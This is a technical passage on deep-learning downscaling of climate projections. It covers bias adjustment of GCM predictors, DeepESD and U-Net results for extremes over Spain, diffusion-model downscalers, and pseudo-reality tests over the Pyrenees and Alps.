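| GCM, future, adjusted | 13 | 4 | 21 | 5 |

Without adjustment, the average future day enters the network at 10 °C, the same as an average day in the reanalysis period, so nothing in the input shows that the climate has warmed.

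The same bias also causes different errors in the two tails. The future hot day enters at 20 °C instead of 21 °C, which is 1 °C too cold, while the cold day enters at 0 °C instead of 5 °C, which is 5 °C too cold. For a day *k* standard deviations above the mean (negative *k* for below), the error in the raw value is (μₕ − μₑ) + *k*(σₕ − σₑ), or −3 + *k* in this example. The excess spread offsets part of the cold bias on hot days and adds to it on cold days. If the GCM were 3 °C too warm instead, the hot day would be 5 °C too warm and the cold day 1 °C too warm.

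These errors can force a network to extrapolate before any warming has happened. The raw cold day of the past, at −3 °C, lies 3.25 reanalysis spreads below the reanalysis mean. If both distributions are normal, thirty years of one calendar month contain about 20 days at least this cold in the GCM and an average of half a day in the reanalysis. In the hot tail, a cold bias instead makes future hot days look more like the training data than they should. If the hottest day in the training data reached 20 °C, the raw hot day would lie just inside the training range and the adjusted one outside it. The adjustment then reveals that the network has to extrapolate, which is a reason to use it but also to expect errors afterwards.

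If the network were linear, the 1 °C bias would not affect the climate-change signal. The hot day warms by 3 °C in both cases, from 17 to 20 °C in the raw predictors and from 18 to 21 °C in the adjusted ones. The bias matters because the network is nonlinear and can respond differently to the same warming at different temperatures.

### A side effect on the extremes

The formula preserves the GCM's change in the monthly mean exactly, but it does not preserve the change in the extremes if the spread changes. Take a day *k* spreads above the mean of its own period, both in the past and in the future. In the raw GCM it moves from μₕ + *k*σₕ to μ_f + *k*σ_f, so its change is

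Δ + *k*(σ_f − σₕ)

After adjustment, the past value is μₑ + *k*σₑ. For the future day, *x* − Δ − μₕ is equal to *k*σ_f, so the adjusted value is *k*σ_f(σₑ/σₕ) + μₑ + Δ. Subtracting the past value gives

Δ + *k*(σₑ/σₕ)(σ_f − σₕ)

The factor σₑ/σₕ rescales the part of the projected change that comes from the GCM's changing spread. If the GCM's spread in the example grows from 5 to 6 °C, the hot day warms by 5 °C before adjustment and 4.6 °C after, and the cold day warms by 1 °C before and 1.4 °C after. If the GCM's historical spread is too small, the adjustment increases the warming on hot days. For example, if the GCM's spread grows from 4 to 5 °C and the reanalysis spread is 5 °C, the adjustment raises the hot day's warming from 5 to 5.5 °C.

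Whether this is a flaw depends on the nature of the GCM's error. The adjustment keeps the relative change in spread, in the example an increase of 20%. That is right if the GCM exaggerates all variability in proportion. If the excess is a fixed amount that stays the same in a warmer climate, the absolute change of 1 °C is the better estimate. Quantile delta mapping, a method that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline for downscaling temperature, makes the second assumption. It finds the future value's rank in the GCM's future distribution, takes the historical reference value of the same rank, and adds the GCM's own change at that rank:

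*y* = F_ref⁻¹(*p*) + [*z* − F_GCM⁻¹(*p*)]

Here *z* is the future GCM value, *p* is its rank as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the two inverse functions return the value at that rank in the historical reference data and in the historical GCM data. For bell curves, this method preserves the raw change Δ + *k*(σ_f − σₕ). In the example with a growing spread, the hot day becomes 23 °C instead of 22.6 °C. Observations can't show which value is better, because both methods match the historical record perfectly.

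In EC-Earth's projection for Europe, the spread of daily temperatures does change, because the coldest days in the north and the hottest days in the south warm more than the mean. Part of any disagreement between downscaled and raw changes in extremes, including the changes in TXx and TNn that González-Abad and Gutiérrez examined over Spain, may therefore arise before the predictors reach the network.

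The adjustment also has a smaller effect on trends. González-Abad and Gutiérrez computed Δ separately for each future period, so the formula rescales the warming within a period along with the rest of the spread. With a steady warming of 0.05 °C a year and a factor of 0.8, the trend within a 30-year period falls to 0.04 °C a year, and the adjusted series jumps by about 0.3 °C between periods. This changes year-by-year plots but not period averages.

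### Eight global models

The 2021 study did not establish whether the network would work as well with other GCMs as it had with EC-Earth. In *Downscaling multi-model climate projection ensembles with deep learning (DeepESD)*, Baño-Medina, Manzanas and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of network to eight GCMs whose cells ranged from about 1.1° to 2.8°. They trained it on 1979–2005, again with ERA-Interim and E-OBS, but dropped the 1000 hPa level, which left 15 predictors. They produced daily temperature and rainfall for Europe from 1975 to 2100 under RCP8.5. They named the dataset DeepESD, a name researchers now also use for the network design.

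Training the network and downscaling one GCM took less than six hours on one computing node, whereas a comparable RCM simulation had taken six months on nine nodes.

The team corrected the predictors' monthly mean and variance with the signal-preserving method. They also tried the standard version, which does not remove the warming Δ first, and obtained substantially different temperature changes because the ratio σₑ/σₕ then multiplies the warming itself. In the worked example, this reduces 3 °C of warming to 2.4 °C. If a GCM has too little variability, the warming grows instead. The team judged the signal-preserving results more plausible because they were closer to the changes in the GCMs and RCMs. This reasoning is partly circular, since the method is designed to retain the GCM's change, but a warming that depends on an error in historical variability is hard to defend on any grounds.

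In the historical period, both the GCMs and 11 RCM runs had large temperature errors over much of the continent, and the RCMs were mostly too cold. Both also had too much rain over most of Europe. DeepESD had almost no bias in either variable, and it improved on the GCMs and RCMs across the whole distribution in the Alps, the Iberian Peninsula and eastern Europe, the three regions examined.

Soares, Johannsen and colleagues (2024) found the same for seven newer GCMs over Iberia in *High-resolution downscaling of CMIP6 Earth system and global climate models*. They used ERA5 predictors, a 0.1° grid and the signal-preserving adjustment. Downscaling reduced the GCMs' typical errors in daily minimum temperature from as much as 4.5 °C to within about 0.5 °C. Daily maximum temperature, which was up to 4 °C too low in the GCMs, came within a few tenths of a degree of the observations. Rainfall improved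 less. Its total bias fell, but the downscaled distribution of daily amounts overlapped with the observed one by only about half, compared with roughly 70% or more for the raw GCMs.

These small historical temperature errors are less impressive than they look. Soares and colleagues trained the final networks on 1979–2014, the same period in which they compared the downscaled GCMs with observations. The adjustment gives the predictors the reanalysis's monthly mean and spread, and the network has learned to turn reanalysis predictors into observed temperatures, so its output should have nearly the observed average whether or not the GCM has realistic weather. The DeepESD comparison has the same limitation.

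The projected changes are a better test. By 2071–2100, most regional averages in all three ensembles had warmed by about 4–6 °C, with similar geographical patterns. The main difference was in central and eastern Europe, where both DeepESD and the RCMs warmed about 0.5–1 °C less than the GCMs. Baño-Medina and colleagues traced DeepESD's weaker warming in the east to one GCM, CNRM-CM5. That can't fully explain a difference of this size, because DeepESD would have to reduce CNRM-CM5's warming by 4 °C to lower the eight-GCM mean by 0.5 °C. Either the reduction in the east was smaller than 0.5 °C or other GCMs contributed to it.

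DeepESD's agreement with the RCMs is weak evidence that the lower figure is correct. According to research that Baño-Medina and colleagues cite, the RCMs warm less because many of them hold air pollution constant. Pollution particles reflect sunlight, so more sunlight reaches the ground as European air becomes cleaner. Simulations with fixed pollution miss this warming. The network's inputs also lack pollution data, so it might underestimate the warming too if cleaner air heats the ground more than the air 1.5 km up. The RCM set was also less diverse than its size implies, since six of the 11 runs used the same RCM, the Swedish RCA4. The DeepESD team left open whether the differences from the GCMs were an improvement or an error.

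Projected warming differed between the GCMs, with a standard deviation of 0.5–1.5 °C depending on the region. DeepESD rightly kept this spread, because a correction based on the past contains no information about which GCM warms by the right amount. The spread in rainfall changes shrank, which may be partly because the team measured them in millimetres per day. A 20% decrease is 0.8 mm in a GCM with 4 mm a day but only 0.4 mm in one with 2 mm. Giving every GCM the same historical rainfall removes differences of this kind without making the projections more certain.

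These results barely changed across ten training runs of the network. They concern averages and broad distributions, not the hottest or coldest day of the year.

### What the adjustment cannot repair

The adjustment works on each variable, grid point and calendar month separately. It can shift and stretch the values on a given day, but it can't move a weather system. If a GCM simulates too many winter storms over France and too few over Scotland, the adjustment will give both places the right average wind and pressure, but too many storms will still cross France. The network will then produce a realistic local pattern for each day from the wrong sequence of weather.

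Shifting and rescaling a series also keeps the days in the same order and, apart from small breaks at the ends of months, leaves the correlation between one day and the next unchanged. If a GCM's heatwaves last four days when they should last six, they will still last four days after the correction.

The adjustment can even make year-to-year variability less realistic. The standard deviation in the formula combines variation among the days of a month with variation in the monthly mean from year to year. Suppose the reanalysis's July temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C between years and 3.5 °C within each July, for a total of about 4 °C (variances add, not standard deviations). A GCM has 1 °C between years and 4.9 °C within them, for a total of 5 °C. The formula multiplies both parts by 0.8, which corrects the total but reduces the variation between years from 1 °C to 0.8 °C, further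 from the true 2 °C. Exceptionally hot summers, which produce many of the highest annual temperatures, become rarer than in the raw simulation.

Adjusting each variable's mean and spread also leaves the correlations between variables unchanged. If hot days are usually dry in the real atmosphere but this relation is too weak in the GCM, it will be just as weak in the adjusted predictors. Correcting each variable separately can also produce combinations of values that could not occur in the GCM. Air at 850 hPa and 10 °C can hold about 9 g/kg of water vapour, so a humidity of 8.5 g/kg is possible. If the correction cools this air by 3 °C and leaves the humidity unchanged, the air contains about 15% more vapour than it can normally hold. Such days almost never occur in the reanalysis data used to train the network.

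Finally, the formula does not change the GCM's warming. If a GCM warms Europe 2 °C too much, its predictors will be 2 °C too warm, even if the adjustment perfectly corrects their historical mean and spread. This is deliberate, because there are no future observations to calibrate a correction against. Biases that grow as the climate warms remain uncorrected for the same reason.

In 2022 Baño-Medina and colleagues called for studies of domain adaptation, which changes the network's training instead of its inputs. Wang and colleagues have since tested one form. They train a small classifier alongside the network to identify, from the network's internal features, whether a day belongs to the past or the future, and they train the network to produce features that make this harder. To keep this from removing the warming signal, the network adds its result to the GCM's interpolated temperature.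 But Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of GCM and RCM simulations and targeted the present-to-future shift, so their experiment does not show whether the method could handle the shift from reanalysis to a GCM.

### Generative downscalers still need a correction

Since 2025 many researchers have used diffusion models for downscaling. These networks learn to turn random noise, step by step, into realistic weather maps, and a coarse field can guide the process. They produce sharper detail than a network trained on squared error and can generate many possible local maps for one coarse field, but these advantages do not correct GCM bias.

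*A Generative Framework for Probabilistic, Spatiotemporally Coherent Downscaling of Climate Simulation* (Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model on eight years of a 6 km reanalysis for a region around the Alps and southern Germany, without any GCM data. To downscale a GCM, the method requires the average of each block of 16 by 16 fine cells to approximately match the GCM's value. The model can therefore distribute warm and cold air within a block but cannot correct the block's average temperature. If the GCM is 2 °C too warm there, the average of the 256 fine cells will also be about 2 °C too warm.

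They therefore corrected the GCM first, using quantile mapping, which replaces each value with the reanalysis value of the same rank. In a test on two GCMs for 2014, the downscaled values closely followed the distribution of the corrected input, including its tails. Some mismatch with the reanalysis remained after the correction and carried over into the diffusion model's output. The team acknowledged that one year is too short to separate a GCM's bias from ordinary differences between years. *Assessing the risk of future Dunkelflaute events for Germany* (2025), a study of spells with little wind and sun, uses a similar design, with bias correction as an optional step before downscaling.

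A downscaling model trained without GCM data can be applied to many GCMs. *GCD* (2026) takes this approach and identifies the mismatch between GCMs and reanalysis as a basic difficulty of downscaling. It learns fine-scale weather from reanalysis and enforces consistency with the GCM only when generating a map. This consistency preserves the GCM's climate-change signal, but it also preserves any coarse-field error that the method treats as information.

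*High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) takes its coarse input from LUCIE, a fast neural network that imitates the global atmosphere. LUCIE's north–south wind lay outside the range of coarse states in the ERA5 training data, and it remained the hardest field to reconstruct. The paper uses diffusion models partly to trace how such errors pass through emulation and downscaling, and explicitly does not assume that the models will remove them.

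*ClimTip-GML* (2026), a global dataset for studying the effects of climate tipping points, applies quantile delta mapping to the GCM output before downscaling. The mapping corrects each grid cell and variable separately, which breaks the consistency between places, days and variables, and the dataset relies on the generative downscaling step to restore it. That step also takes the two previous days as input, so it can smooth the transition from day to day. It is much less able to lengthen a heatwave that the GCM ended too soon, because the coarse fields still determine the large-scale weather.

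*Generating realistic global precipitation fields from modelled atmospheric circulation* (2025) applies the correction between two networks. The first estimates coarse rainfall from humidity, wind and pressure, and the second adds detail. Both train only on ERA5. When the input comes from a GCM, quantile delta mapping corrects the first network's rainfall estimate, and noise added before the second network then hides some of the remaining differences. More noise hides more of these differences but also more of the GCM's own pattern.

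A correction applied after downscaling may address a different error from one applied to the predictors. *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies* (2026) applies quantile mapping to the finished maps, calibrated on validation data by comparing the diffusion model's output with the fine-scale reference. This removes systematic errors that the diffusion model makes with reanalysis predictors. It does not account for GCM errors, so a study that replaced the reanalysis with GCM fields would need a further correction for those.

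## Spain: projected changes in the hottest day and the coldest night of the year

The DeepESD projections for Europe preserved most of the GCMs' average warming, but few of the days in an average require a network to extrapolate. For Spain, González-Abad and Gutiérrez also examined the hottest day (TXx) and the coldest night (TNn) of the year. They trained DeepESD and a U-Net on the ERA5 predictors and 5 km Spanish observations described earlier, drove both with the same adjusted fields from two GCMs, and compared the projected changes with those of the GCMs. Only the networks differed, so they account for any difference between the two projections.

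### From 13 coarse maps to 21,594 grid points

Both networks take as input 13 maps of about 30 by 40 cells, covering the area from the Sahara to northern Scandinavia and from the mid-Atlantic to eastern Europe. They output one temperature for each of the 21,594 points of the Spanish grid.

DeepESD starts with three convolutional layers of 50, 25 and 10 filters, each followed by the ReLU function. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the maps and responds to a local pattern, such as a sharp change in temperature from one cell to the next. The last of these layers outputs ten maps, which together hold roughly 10,000 numbers. The dense layer then computes the temperature at each grid point as a weighted sum of all these numbers, using separate weights for each point. The temperatures in Seville and on a Pyrenean peak can therefore respond differently to the same weather. But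 each point has about as many weights as there are training days (roughly 10,000, after a tenth of the 31 years is set aside for validation), so many different sets of weights can fit the record well.

The U-Net pads the maps with zeros to 64 by 64 cells. Its encoder alternates convolutions with pooling, which shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block of cells. The decoder then enlarges them to 256 by 256 cells with transposed convolutions. Skip connections copy the maps from each encoder stage to the matching decoder stage, which restores detail that pooling removed. The U-Net has more layers than DeepESD but fewer weights, because it applies the same ones at every location.

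### Why squared error flattens the tails

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. González-Abad and Gutiérrez tried two for temperature. The mean squared error over *N* examples is

*J* = (1/*N*) Σ (*ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *ŷ* is the predicted and *y* the observed temperature. With the distributional loss, the network predicts a bell curve for each point and day, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The loss for one observation is, apart from a constant,

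log *σ* + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)

The squared term becomes large if *σ* is too small, and the logarithm becomes large if *σ* is too large. With a fixed *σ*, the formula reduces to the squared error. The researchers draw a random value from each point's curve to obtain a temperature map.

A network trained on squared error tends towards the average local temperature for each atmospheric state. The effect on the tails follows from a standard identity:

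Var(*y*) = Var(E[*y* | *x*]) + E[Var(*y* | *x*)]

The variance of local temperature is the sum of the variance that the predictors explain and the variance that they don't. An ideal squared-error network reproduces only the explained part. Suppose that summer afternoon temperatures at some location have a standard deviation of 4 °C, and that the part the predictors don't explain has a standard deviation of 2 °C. The network's output then has a standard deviation of √(16 − 4), or about 3.5 °C. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the hottest of 92 summer days lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the network's TXx will be about 1.3 °C too low.

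A constant error cancels in the climate-change signal, so this error affects the signal only if the spread changes. If the total and unexplained spread both grow by a quarter, TXx rises by 2.5 °C more than the mean in reality but by 2.2 °C more than the mean in the network, which therefore underestimates the increase by 0.3 °C.

Drawing from the bell curve restores the missing spread but makes individual days less accurate. Even a perfectly calibrated network has a root mean square error √2 times as large as when it predicts the mean, because the random part of the prediction is unrelated to the random part of the observation. The draws are also separate for each grid cell, so a cell can be several degrees warmer than its neighbour for no physical reason.

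### The test on 2011–2020

With ERA5 predictors for 2011–2020, DeepESD and the U-Net both reproduced average temperatures well. The squared-error versions narrowed the distribution of daily minimum temperature, as theory predicts, making the coldest nights too warm and the mildest nights too cool. The warm bias was larger for TNn than for the 2nd percentile. The distributional loss removed most of these errors but made TNn too low. For daily maximum temperature it helped little, and its results depended more on the starting weights, especially in the U-Net. DeepESD had slightly smaller daily errors than the U-Net. González-Abad and Gutiérrez chose the squared-error versions for the projections because they performed well and were simpler.

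The remaining errors included a large warm bias in TNn over the northwest. Both networks also overestimated TNn and TXx over the Sierra Nevada mountains in the southeast. In central Spain, DeepESD overestimated TXx relative to the U-Net. The seven copies of each network agreed closely on all these biases. Based on this evaluation, DeepESD might well have seemed the more likely of the two to mishandle future heat.

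### Projected warming

The driving GCMs were EC-Earth3-Veg and MPI-ESM1-2-LR, which warms less. Both followed SSP3-7.0, a high-emissions scenario. González-Abad and Gutiérrez calculated changes from 1980–2014 to three later periods, the last being 2071–2100, and reported the median of the seven copies. The table gives the differences from EC-Earth3-Veg's own changes.

| Statistic | DeepESD | U-Net |
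|---|---|---|
| Mean daily minimum | close to the GCM | up to 0.5 °C less warming, mainly in the northwest |
| Mean daily maximum | up to 0.5 °C more warming | close to the GCM |
| TNn | up to 1 °C less warming, concentrated in the mountains | up to 1 °C less warming, concentrated in the mountains |
| TXx | slightly more warming, by about 0.5 °C at most | up to 1.7 °C less warming |

The average changes in both networks differ from the GCM's by no more than about 10% of the warming. However, DeepESD projects more afternoon warming than the GCM, and the U-Net projects less night warming, so the gap between day and night warming is up to about half a degree larger in both networks than in the GCM.

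The clearest failure is the U-Net's TXx, whose shortfall grows with each period and reaches 1.7 °C (the paper's conclusions give 1.5 °C). The shortfall also appears with MPI-ESM1-2-LR, so it does not depend on one unusually warm GCM. DeepESD's overshoot appears mainly with the warmer GCM. With MPI-ESM1-2-LR, DeepESD's change in TXx has a plausible size but a different geographical pattern.

The seven copies were trained on the same data with the same loss and had nearly identical historical scores, yet their projections differed, most of all for TXx. For EC-Earth3-Veg, the U-Net projections differed most near the coast. Thirty-one years of observations evidently do not determine how either design responds to the hottest days of a warmer climate. The spread among copies is a useful warning but a poor estimate of the error, because it measures only the effect of the starting weights and excludes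 any shortfall that all copies share.

### Why the U-Net underestimates the change in TXx

Flattening by the squared-error loss cannot be the main cause, since DeepESD used the same loss and did not fall short. In the example above, flattening accounted for only 0.3 °C even with a large increase in spread. Adjusting the GCM's predictors can also alter changes in extremes, but both networks received the same adjusted fields.

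González-Abad and Gutiérrez suspect that the U-Net extrapolates poorly because it is fully convolutional. They argue that applying the same weights everywhere may limit it to learning fairly simple functions. They note that U-Nets trained on RCM output had already shown a similar weakness.

The Spanish set-up is hard for the U-Net because the predictors include no elevation map and standardising each grid point removes the average difference between north and south. To give Seville and the Pyrenees different temperatures, the U-Net has to infer position indirectly, for example from the border of zeros around its input. DeepESD avoids this problem because each output point has its own weights. But shared weights would more naturally produce the wrong spatial pattern of warming than too little warming across the whole country. A compromise between places that respond strongly to warm air and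 places that respond weakly should give too little warming in some places and too much in others.

The U-Net's depth may also explain its results in Spain, where it projected normal warming on ordinary days and too little on the hottest ones. The U-Net passes its signal through many more nonlinear layers than DeepESD, whose final step is linear. In the earlier experiments with image and text networks, unfamiliar inputs pulled the output of deep networks towards the training average, which would produce roughly this pattern.

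The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two designs differ in depth, pooling, skip connections and number of weights as well as in the final layer. An earlier study of Saxony, Germany, found a U-Net slightly better than DeepESD, and González-Abad and Gutiérrez point out that this U-Net ended in a dense layer. That study covered only the present climate, so it is weak evidence about extrapolation. Adding a dense layer to the Spanish U-Net and repeating the projection would be a more direct test.

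### DeepESD's overshoot and the evidence from South America

González-Abad and Gutiérrez tentatively attribute DeepESD's excess warming to its dense layer. An earlier study using explainability methods found that DeepESD could learn spurious patterns when trained on all of North America, which spans very different climates. González-Abad and Gutiérrez also cite *Regional climate projections of daily extreme temperatures in Argentina applying statistical downscaling* (Balmaceda-Huarte, Olmo and Bettolli, 2023) as an earlier case of the overshoot.

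The Argentine results do not fit this explanation well. Balmaceda-Huarte and colleagues compared analogues, linear regression and small, fully dense neural networks, but no convolutional networks, at 101 weather stations. Linear regression was the method that exaggerated the GCMs' summer warming, in the version that used the main spatial patterns of the whole predictor region. The neural networks typically underestimated the warming. They had sigmoid activation functions, which level off for extreme inputs, as the logistic network did in the one-predictor experiments. When the methods used only the four grid cells nearest to each station, all three projected changes similar to those of the GCMs and RCMs.

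Distant predictors may therefore matter more than dense layers themselves. Neighbouring grid cells have nearly the same temperature every day, so a regression can fit the past almost equally well with very different weights. Suppose the local temperature equals that of cell A, but the fitted regression is 3A − 2B. As long as A and B rise and fall together, the two formulas give the same result. If A then warms by 4.5 °C and B by 4 °C, the correct local warming is 4.5 °C but the regression gives 5.5 °C. DeepESD's dense layer has thousands of such overlapping inputs, some from as far away as Scandinavia.

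In southern South America, Balmaceda Huarte, Baño Medina and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of convolutional neural networks for downscaling daily temperatures*, report that convolutional networks extrapolated well in a pseudo-reality test, especially with linear activation functions. The networks were of the DeepESD type, which includes a dense layer, so a dense layer does not by itself prevent sound extrapolation. The study also found that the networks handled overlapping predictors better than conventional regression did.

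Glatstein, Balmaceda-Huarte and Bettolli (2025), in *Downscaling a heat stress index in southern South America using deep-learning*, trained networks on the summers of 1991–2020 and tested them on four later ones. The networks did best with a small predictor region. With a large one, linear activation outperformed ReLU, and the two differed more than with the small region. The tests covered recent summers, not a much warmer climate, but they suggest that combining a large predictor region with nonlinear layers is risky.

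Some of the extra warming could also be real. Soares and colleagues used networks similar to DeepESD over Iberia and examined the 90th percentile of daily maximum temperature, a milder extreme than TXx. Under a very high emissions scenario, both the GCMs and the networks projected increases of more than 8 °C in places by 2071–2100. The networks projected such increases over a wider area, with local increases above 9 °C. They also projected strong warming on the southern coast, where the GCMs stayed below 6 °C. Soares and colleagues interpret the difference as added local detail. That interpretation is plausible on the coast, where a GCM cell can mix land with sea, which warms more slowly. It is less convincing inland, and a network that exaggerated hot-day warming would produce much the same map.

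### The coldest night

For the coldest night of the year (TNn), the GCM, EC-Earth3-Veg, projects a broad area of strong warming in northeastern Spain. Both networks instead project weaker warming concentrated over mountains, particularly the Pyrenees. González-Abad and Gutiérrez leave open whether this difference is useful local detail or a failure to extrapolate.

Extrapolation is a less likely cause here than for TXx, because warming moves the coldest nights towards the middle of the training range. In Argentina, the analogue method projected almost no summer warming when it searched for similar days across the whole region, because it cannot exceed the temperatures in its archive. But its winter projections of minimum temperature resembled those of the other methods. Balmaceda-Huarte and colleagues explain that future winter nights resemble nights that already occur in warmer seasons,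 so the archive contains suitable matches.

Both networks made the coldest nights of 2011–2020 too warm, and a decrease in this bias over time could explain part of the weaker signal. For example, if the true TNn rose from −10 °C to −6 °C while a network's TNn rose from −8 °C to −5 °C, the network would show 3 °C of warming instead of 4 °C. Its bias would have fallen from 2 °C to 1 °C because milder nights are easier to predict. Tests on 2011–2020 alone could not show how the bias would change in the future.

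The pools of cold air that weaken the link between valley temperatures and the air above could explain the mountain pattern. They also form on clear, still nights, while summits stand in the free air and follow its temperature closely. From ordinary weather, a network might learn that each extra degree aloft adds 0.9 °C on a summit and 0.4 °C in a valley. If the air aloft then warms by 4 °C, the network will project 3.6 °C of warming on the summit and 1.6 °C in the valley, so the projected warming is weaker overall and strongest in the mountains.

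That projection would be right only if climate change affected valleys in the same way as a passing mild spell. It probably does not, because additional greenhouse gases also send more heat radiation down to the valley floor at night. The networks' predictors include humidity but not carbon dioxide concentration. The contrast between mountains and valleys could then be partly real, but the average warming would still be too weak.

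Snow loss could also concentrate warming in the mountains, because snow-covered ground reflects sunlight and cools strongly at night. The networks projected warming in the right places for this effect, but the warming was small, and snow loss should make it strong. The predictors include no snow variable, so the networks could represent the effect only through its past association with weather higher in the atmosphere.

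Evidence from other studies is inconclusive. Soares and colleagues found that the coldest tenth of Iberian nights warmed less than the average night, but their projections showed the strongest warming in the south-centre and east of the peninsula, not in the mountains. In Argentina, the statistical methods that used predictors from the whole region projected more warming of winter nights than both the GCMs and the methods that used nearby predictors. Neither study examined TNn, but they show that errors in cold temperatures do not always have the same sign or location.

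### What ten test years could not reveal

The test decade was only a little warmer than the training period, so a network that underestimates warming can still score well. Suppose a network reproduces only 70% of any rise in TXx. If the hottest days of 2011–2020 were 1 °C hotter than those of 1980–2010, its estimates would be 0.3 °C too low, which is easy to overlook among local biases of a similar or larger size. If TXx rose by 5 °C, the error would be 1.5 °C.

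The rule for stopping training was also poorly suited to finding the problem. González-Abad and Gutiérrez stopped each run when the loss on a random tenth of the training days no longer improved. Weather persists for several days, so most of these validation days closely resembled neighbouring days used for training. The rule guards against memorising individual days but doesn't test how the model performs in hotter climates.

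The mismatch between the historical test and the projections was even clearer for rainfall. The distributional loss describes the chance of rain and the amount on wet days, while an asymmetric loss adds a penalty for underestimates that increases with the rarity of the observed amount. Models trained with the distributional loss reproduced heavy rain best in 2011–2020, although DeepESD overestimated the wettest day of the year by about 25%. In the projections, these models projected an increase in average rainfall along the east coast, where EC-Earth3-Veg becomes drier. Their changes in the wettest day were noisy because they draw the amount at each grid point separately. DeepESD with the asymmetric loss underestimated the historical extremes, but its projected changes were closest to the GCM's. The U-Net with the same loss failed on the wettest day. Bettolli, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2024),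 in *Modeling local precipitation in Southern South America using Deep Learning*, likewise found that the choice of loss changed the projected rainfall signal in the arid regions of northern Chile and northwestern Argentina.

### Diffusion and flow models on the Canary Islands

Newer generative networks avoid the flattening without sampling each grid point separately. Esquivel-González, González and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Diffusion and Rectified Flow Models for Multivariate Statistical Climate Downscaling*, tested them on the Canary Islands, where Mount Teide rises to 3,715 m and the climate varies over short distances. They used the same 13 ERA5 predictors as the Spanish comparison and predicted daily maximum and minimum temperature and rainfall together on a 2.5 km grid. They trained the networks on 1990–2010, validated them on 2011–2012 and tested them on 2013–2022.

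The diffusion model ClimDiT works on compressed maps. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses and reconstructs maps, reduces the three local fields to a small grid of numbers. ClimDiT generates such a grid, and the autoencoder turns it back into maps. A second version uses rectified flow, which learns to move from noise to a finished map along a nearly straight path.

Esquivel-González and colleagues also examined which checkpoint to keep. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and researchers usually keep the one with the smallest average error on the validation data. As ClimDiT trained, its average error kept falling while its errors in the 2nd and 98th percentiles grew. The team therefore chose checkpoints using a combined score, the root mean square error plus half the sum of the errors in the two percentiles. The table gives the results for 2013–2022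 as medians over the islands, for versions of each network that predict all three variables.

| Network and choice of checkpoint | Error in daily maximum | Bias in TXx | Bias in TNn |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, average error only | 1.37 °C | −1.33 °C | +0.96 °C |
| U-Net, combined score | 1.41 °C | −0.18 °C | +0.67 °C |
| DeepESD, average error only | 1.39 °C | −1.84 °C | +1.00 °C |
| DeepESD, combined score | 1.40 °C | −1.65 °C | +0.69 °C |
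| ClimDiT, combined score | 1.28 °C | +0.12 °C | +0.06 °C |

Choosing the U-Net's checkpoint by squared error, as is usual, reduced the average error by 0.04 °C but made the hottest day of the year (TXx) more than 1 °C cooler. The Spanish networks also stopped training based on squared error alone, so the choice of checkpoint may explain some of their errors in the extremes. It is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall in the U-Net's projected TXx, because a constant bias would cancel in the projected change, and DeepESD did not fall short even though González-Abad and Gutiérrez chose its checkpoints in the same way.

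On the islands, the U-Net had a much smaller TXx bias than DeepESD with the combined score, whereas in the Spanish projections DeepESD's TXx changes were far closer to the GCM's. The regions and training details differ, but a small bias in the present climate does not guarantee a reliable projected change.

ClimDiT had almost no bias in either extreme. It samples a whole map at once, so its temperature fields are spatially coherent. On a structural similarity index, where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.96 for minimum temperature, compared with 0.81 for the distributional version of DeepESD. The rectified-flow version had similar average errors but slightly underestimated the hottest days.

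All these results come from reanalysis predictors, in a decade close to the training period. A diffusion model that reproduces the spread of local temperatures around a given atmospheric state can still respond too weakly when that state becomes warmer. Compression adds uncertainty because the part of the autoencoder that reconstructs the maps was also trained only on past temperatures and would have to produce higher ones. Esquivel-González and colleagues call for tests under future warming and in climates where the learned relations may change.

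## The Pyrenees: changing the driving climate model and changing the climate

The Spanish projections combined both shifts. Networks trained on ERA5 were applied to a GCM's fields for a warmer climate, and the results could be checked only against the GCM itself. A year earlier, Hernanz Lázaro and colleagues had tested each shift separately in pseudo-reality, where a simulation provides the reference values.

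They used RCA4, the Swedish RCM that also supplied most of the regional runs in the European comparison, as a stand-in for the real world. It ran on a 0.11° grid (about 12 km) over a domain centred on the Pyrenees, driven by the French GCM CNRM-CM5. They compared a U-Net, a linear regression and an interpolation as emulators of RCA4. The interpolation shows how well a method does without learning any local detail.

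In the first experiment, they applied the emulators to GCMs other than CNRM-CM5. The U-Net's performance dropped considerably. The linear regression's dropped by a similar amount, so they attributed the drop to the task rather than to the network.

In the second, they trained the emulators on the present climate and tested them on the future. The emulators reproduced the averages well, but warm extremes had errors of up to 5 °C, and the U-Net's errors were larger than the linear regression's. These errors are in the future temperature rather than its change, so they can include a flattening of the hottest days already present in today's climate. In the earlier example with squared error, that flattening was about 1.3 °C. An error of 5 °C is as large as the strongest mean warming that EC-Earth projected for Europe by the end of the century.

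### Perfect and imperfect predictors

The emulators lost skill with a new GCM whether they had trained on perfect predictors (the RCM's own fields, coarsened) or imperfect ones (the raw fields of the driving GCM).

The choice matters because an RCM computes its own winds, clouds and temperatures inside the region, rather than only adding detail to its GCM's weather. Doury, Somot and colleagues (2022), in *Regional climate model emulator based on deep learning*, measured how much the two differ around southern France and the Pyrenees. They correlated each day's 700 hPa temperature map from the GCM CNRM-CM5 with the coarsened map from ALADIN63, a French RCM that it drives. The average correlation was 0.9, but on one day in ten it was below 0.75. One November, the RCM simulated a cold spell across the whole domain that the GCM did not.

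On such a day, an imperfect pair matches a mild coarse map with cold local temperatures. Doury and colleagues chose perfect predictors so that the network would not learn a relation that does not exist.

Baño-Medina, Iturbide and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections*, compared the two approaches over the Alps. They trained DeepESD networks on data from 1996–2005 and 2090–2099 to reproduce ALADIN63's daily temperature at 8,836 land points. They tested them on 2041–2050, so the networks did not have to extrapolate. The root mean square error was about 1 °C with perfect predictors and 2–3 °C with imperfect ones. South of the main mountain ranges, the correlation between emulated and simulated year-to-year variations was above 0.9 with perfect predictors and 0.7 with imperfect ones.

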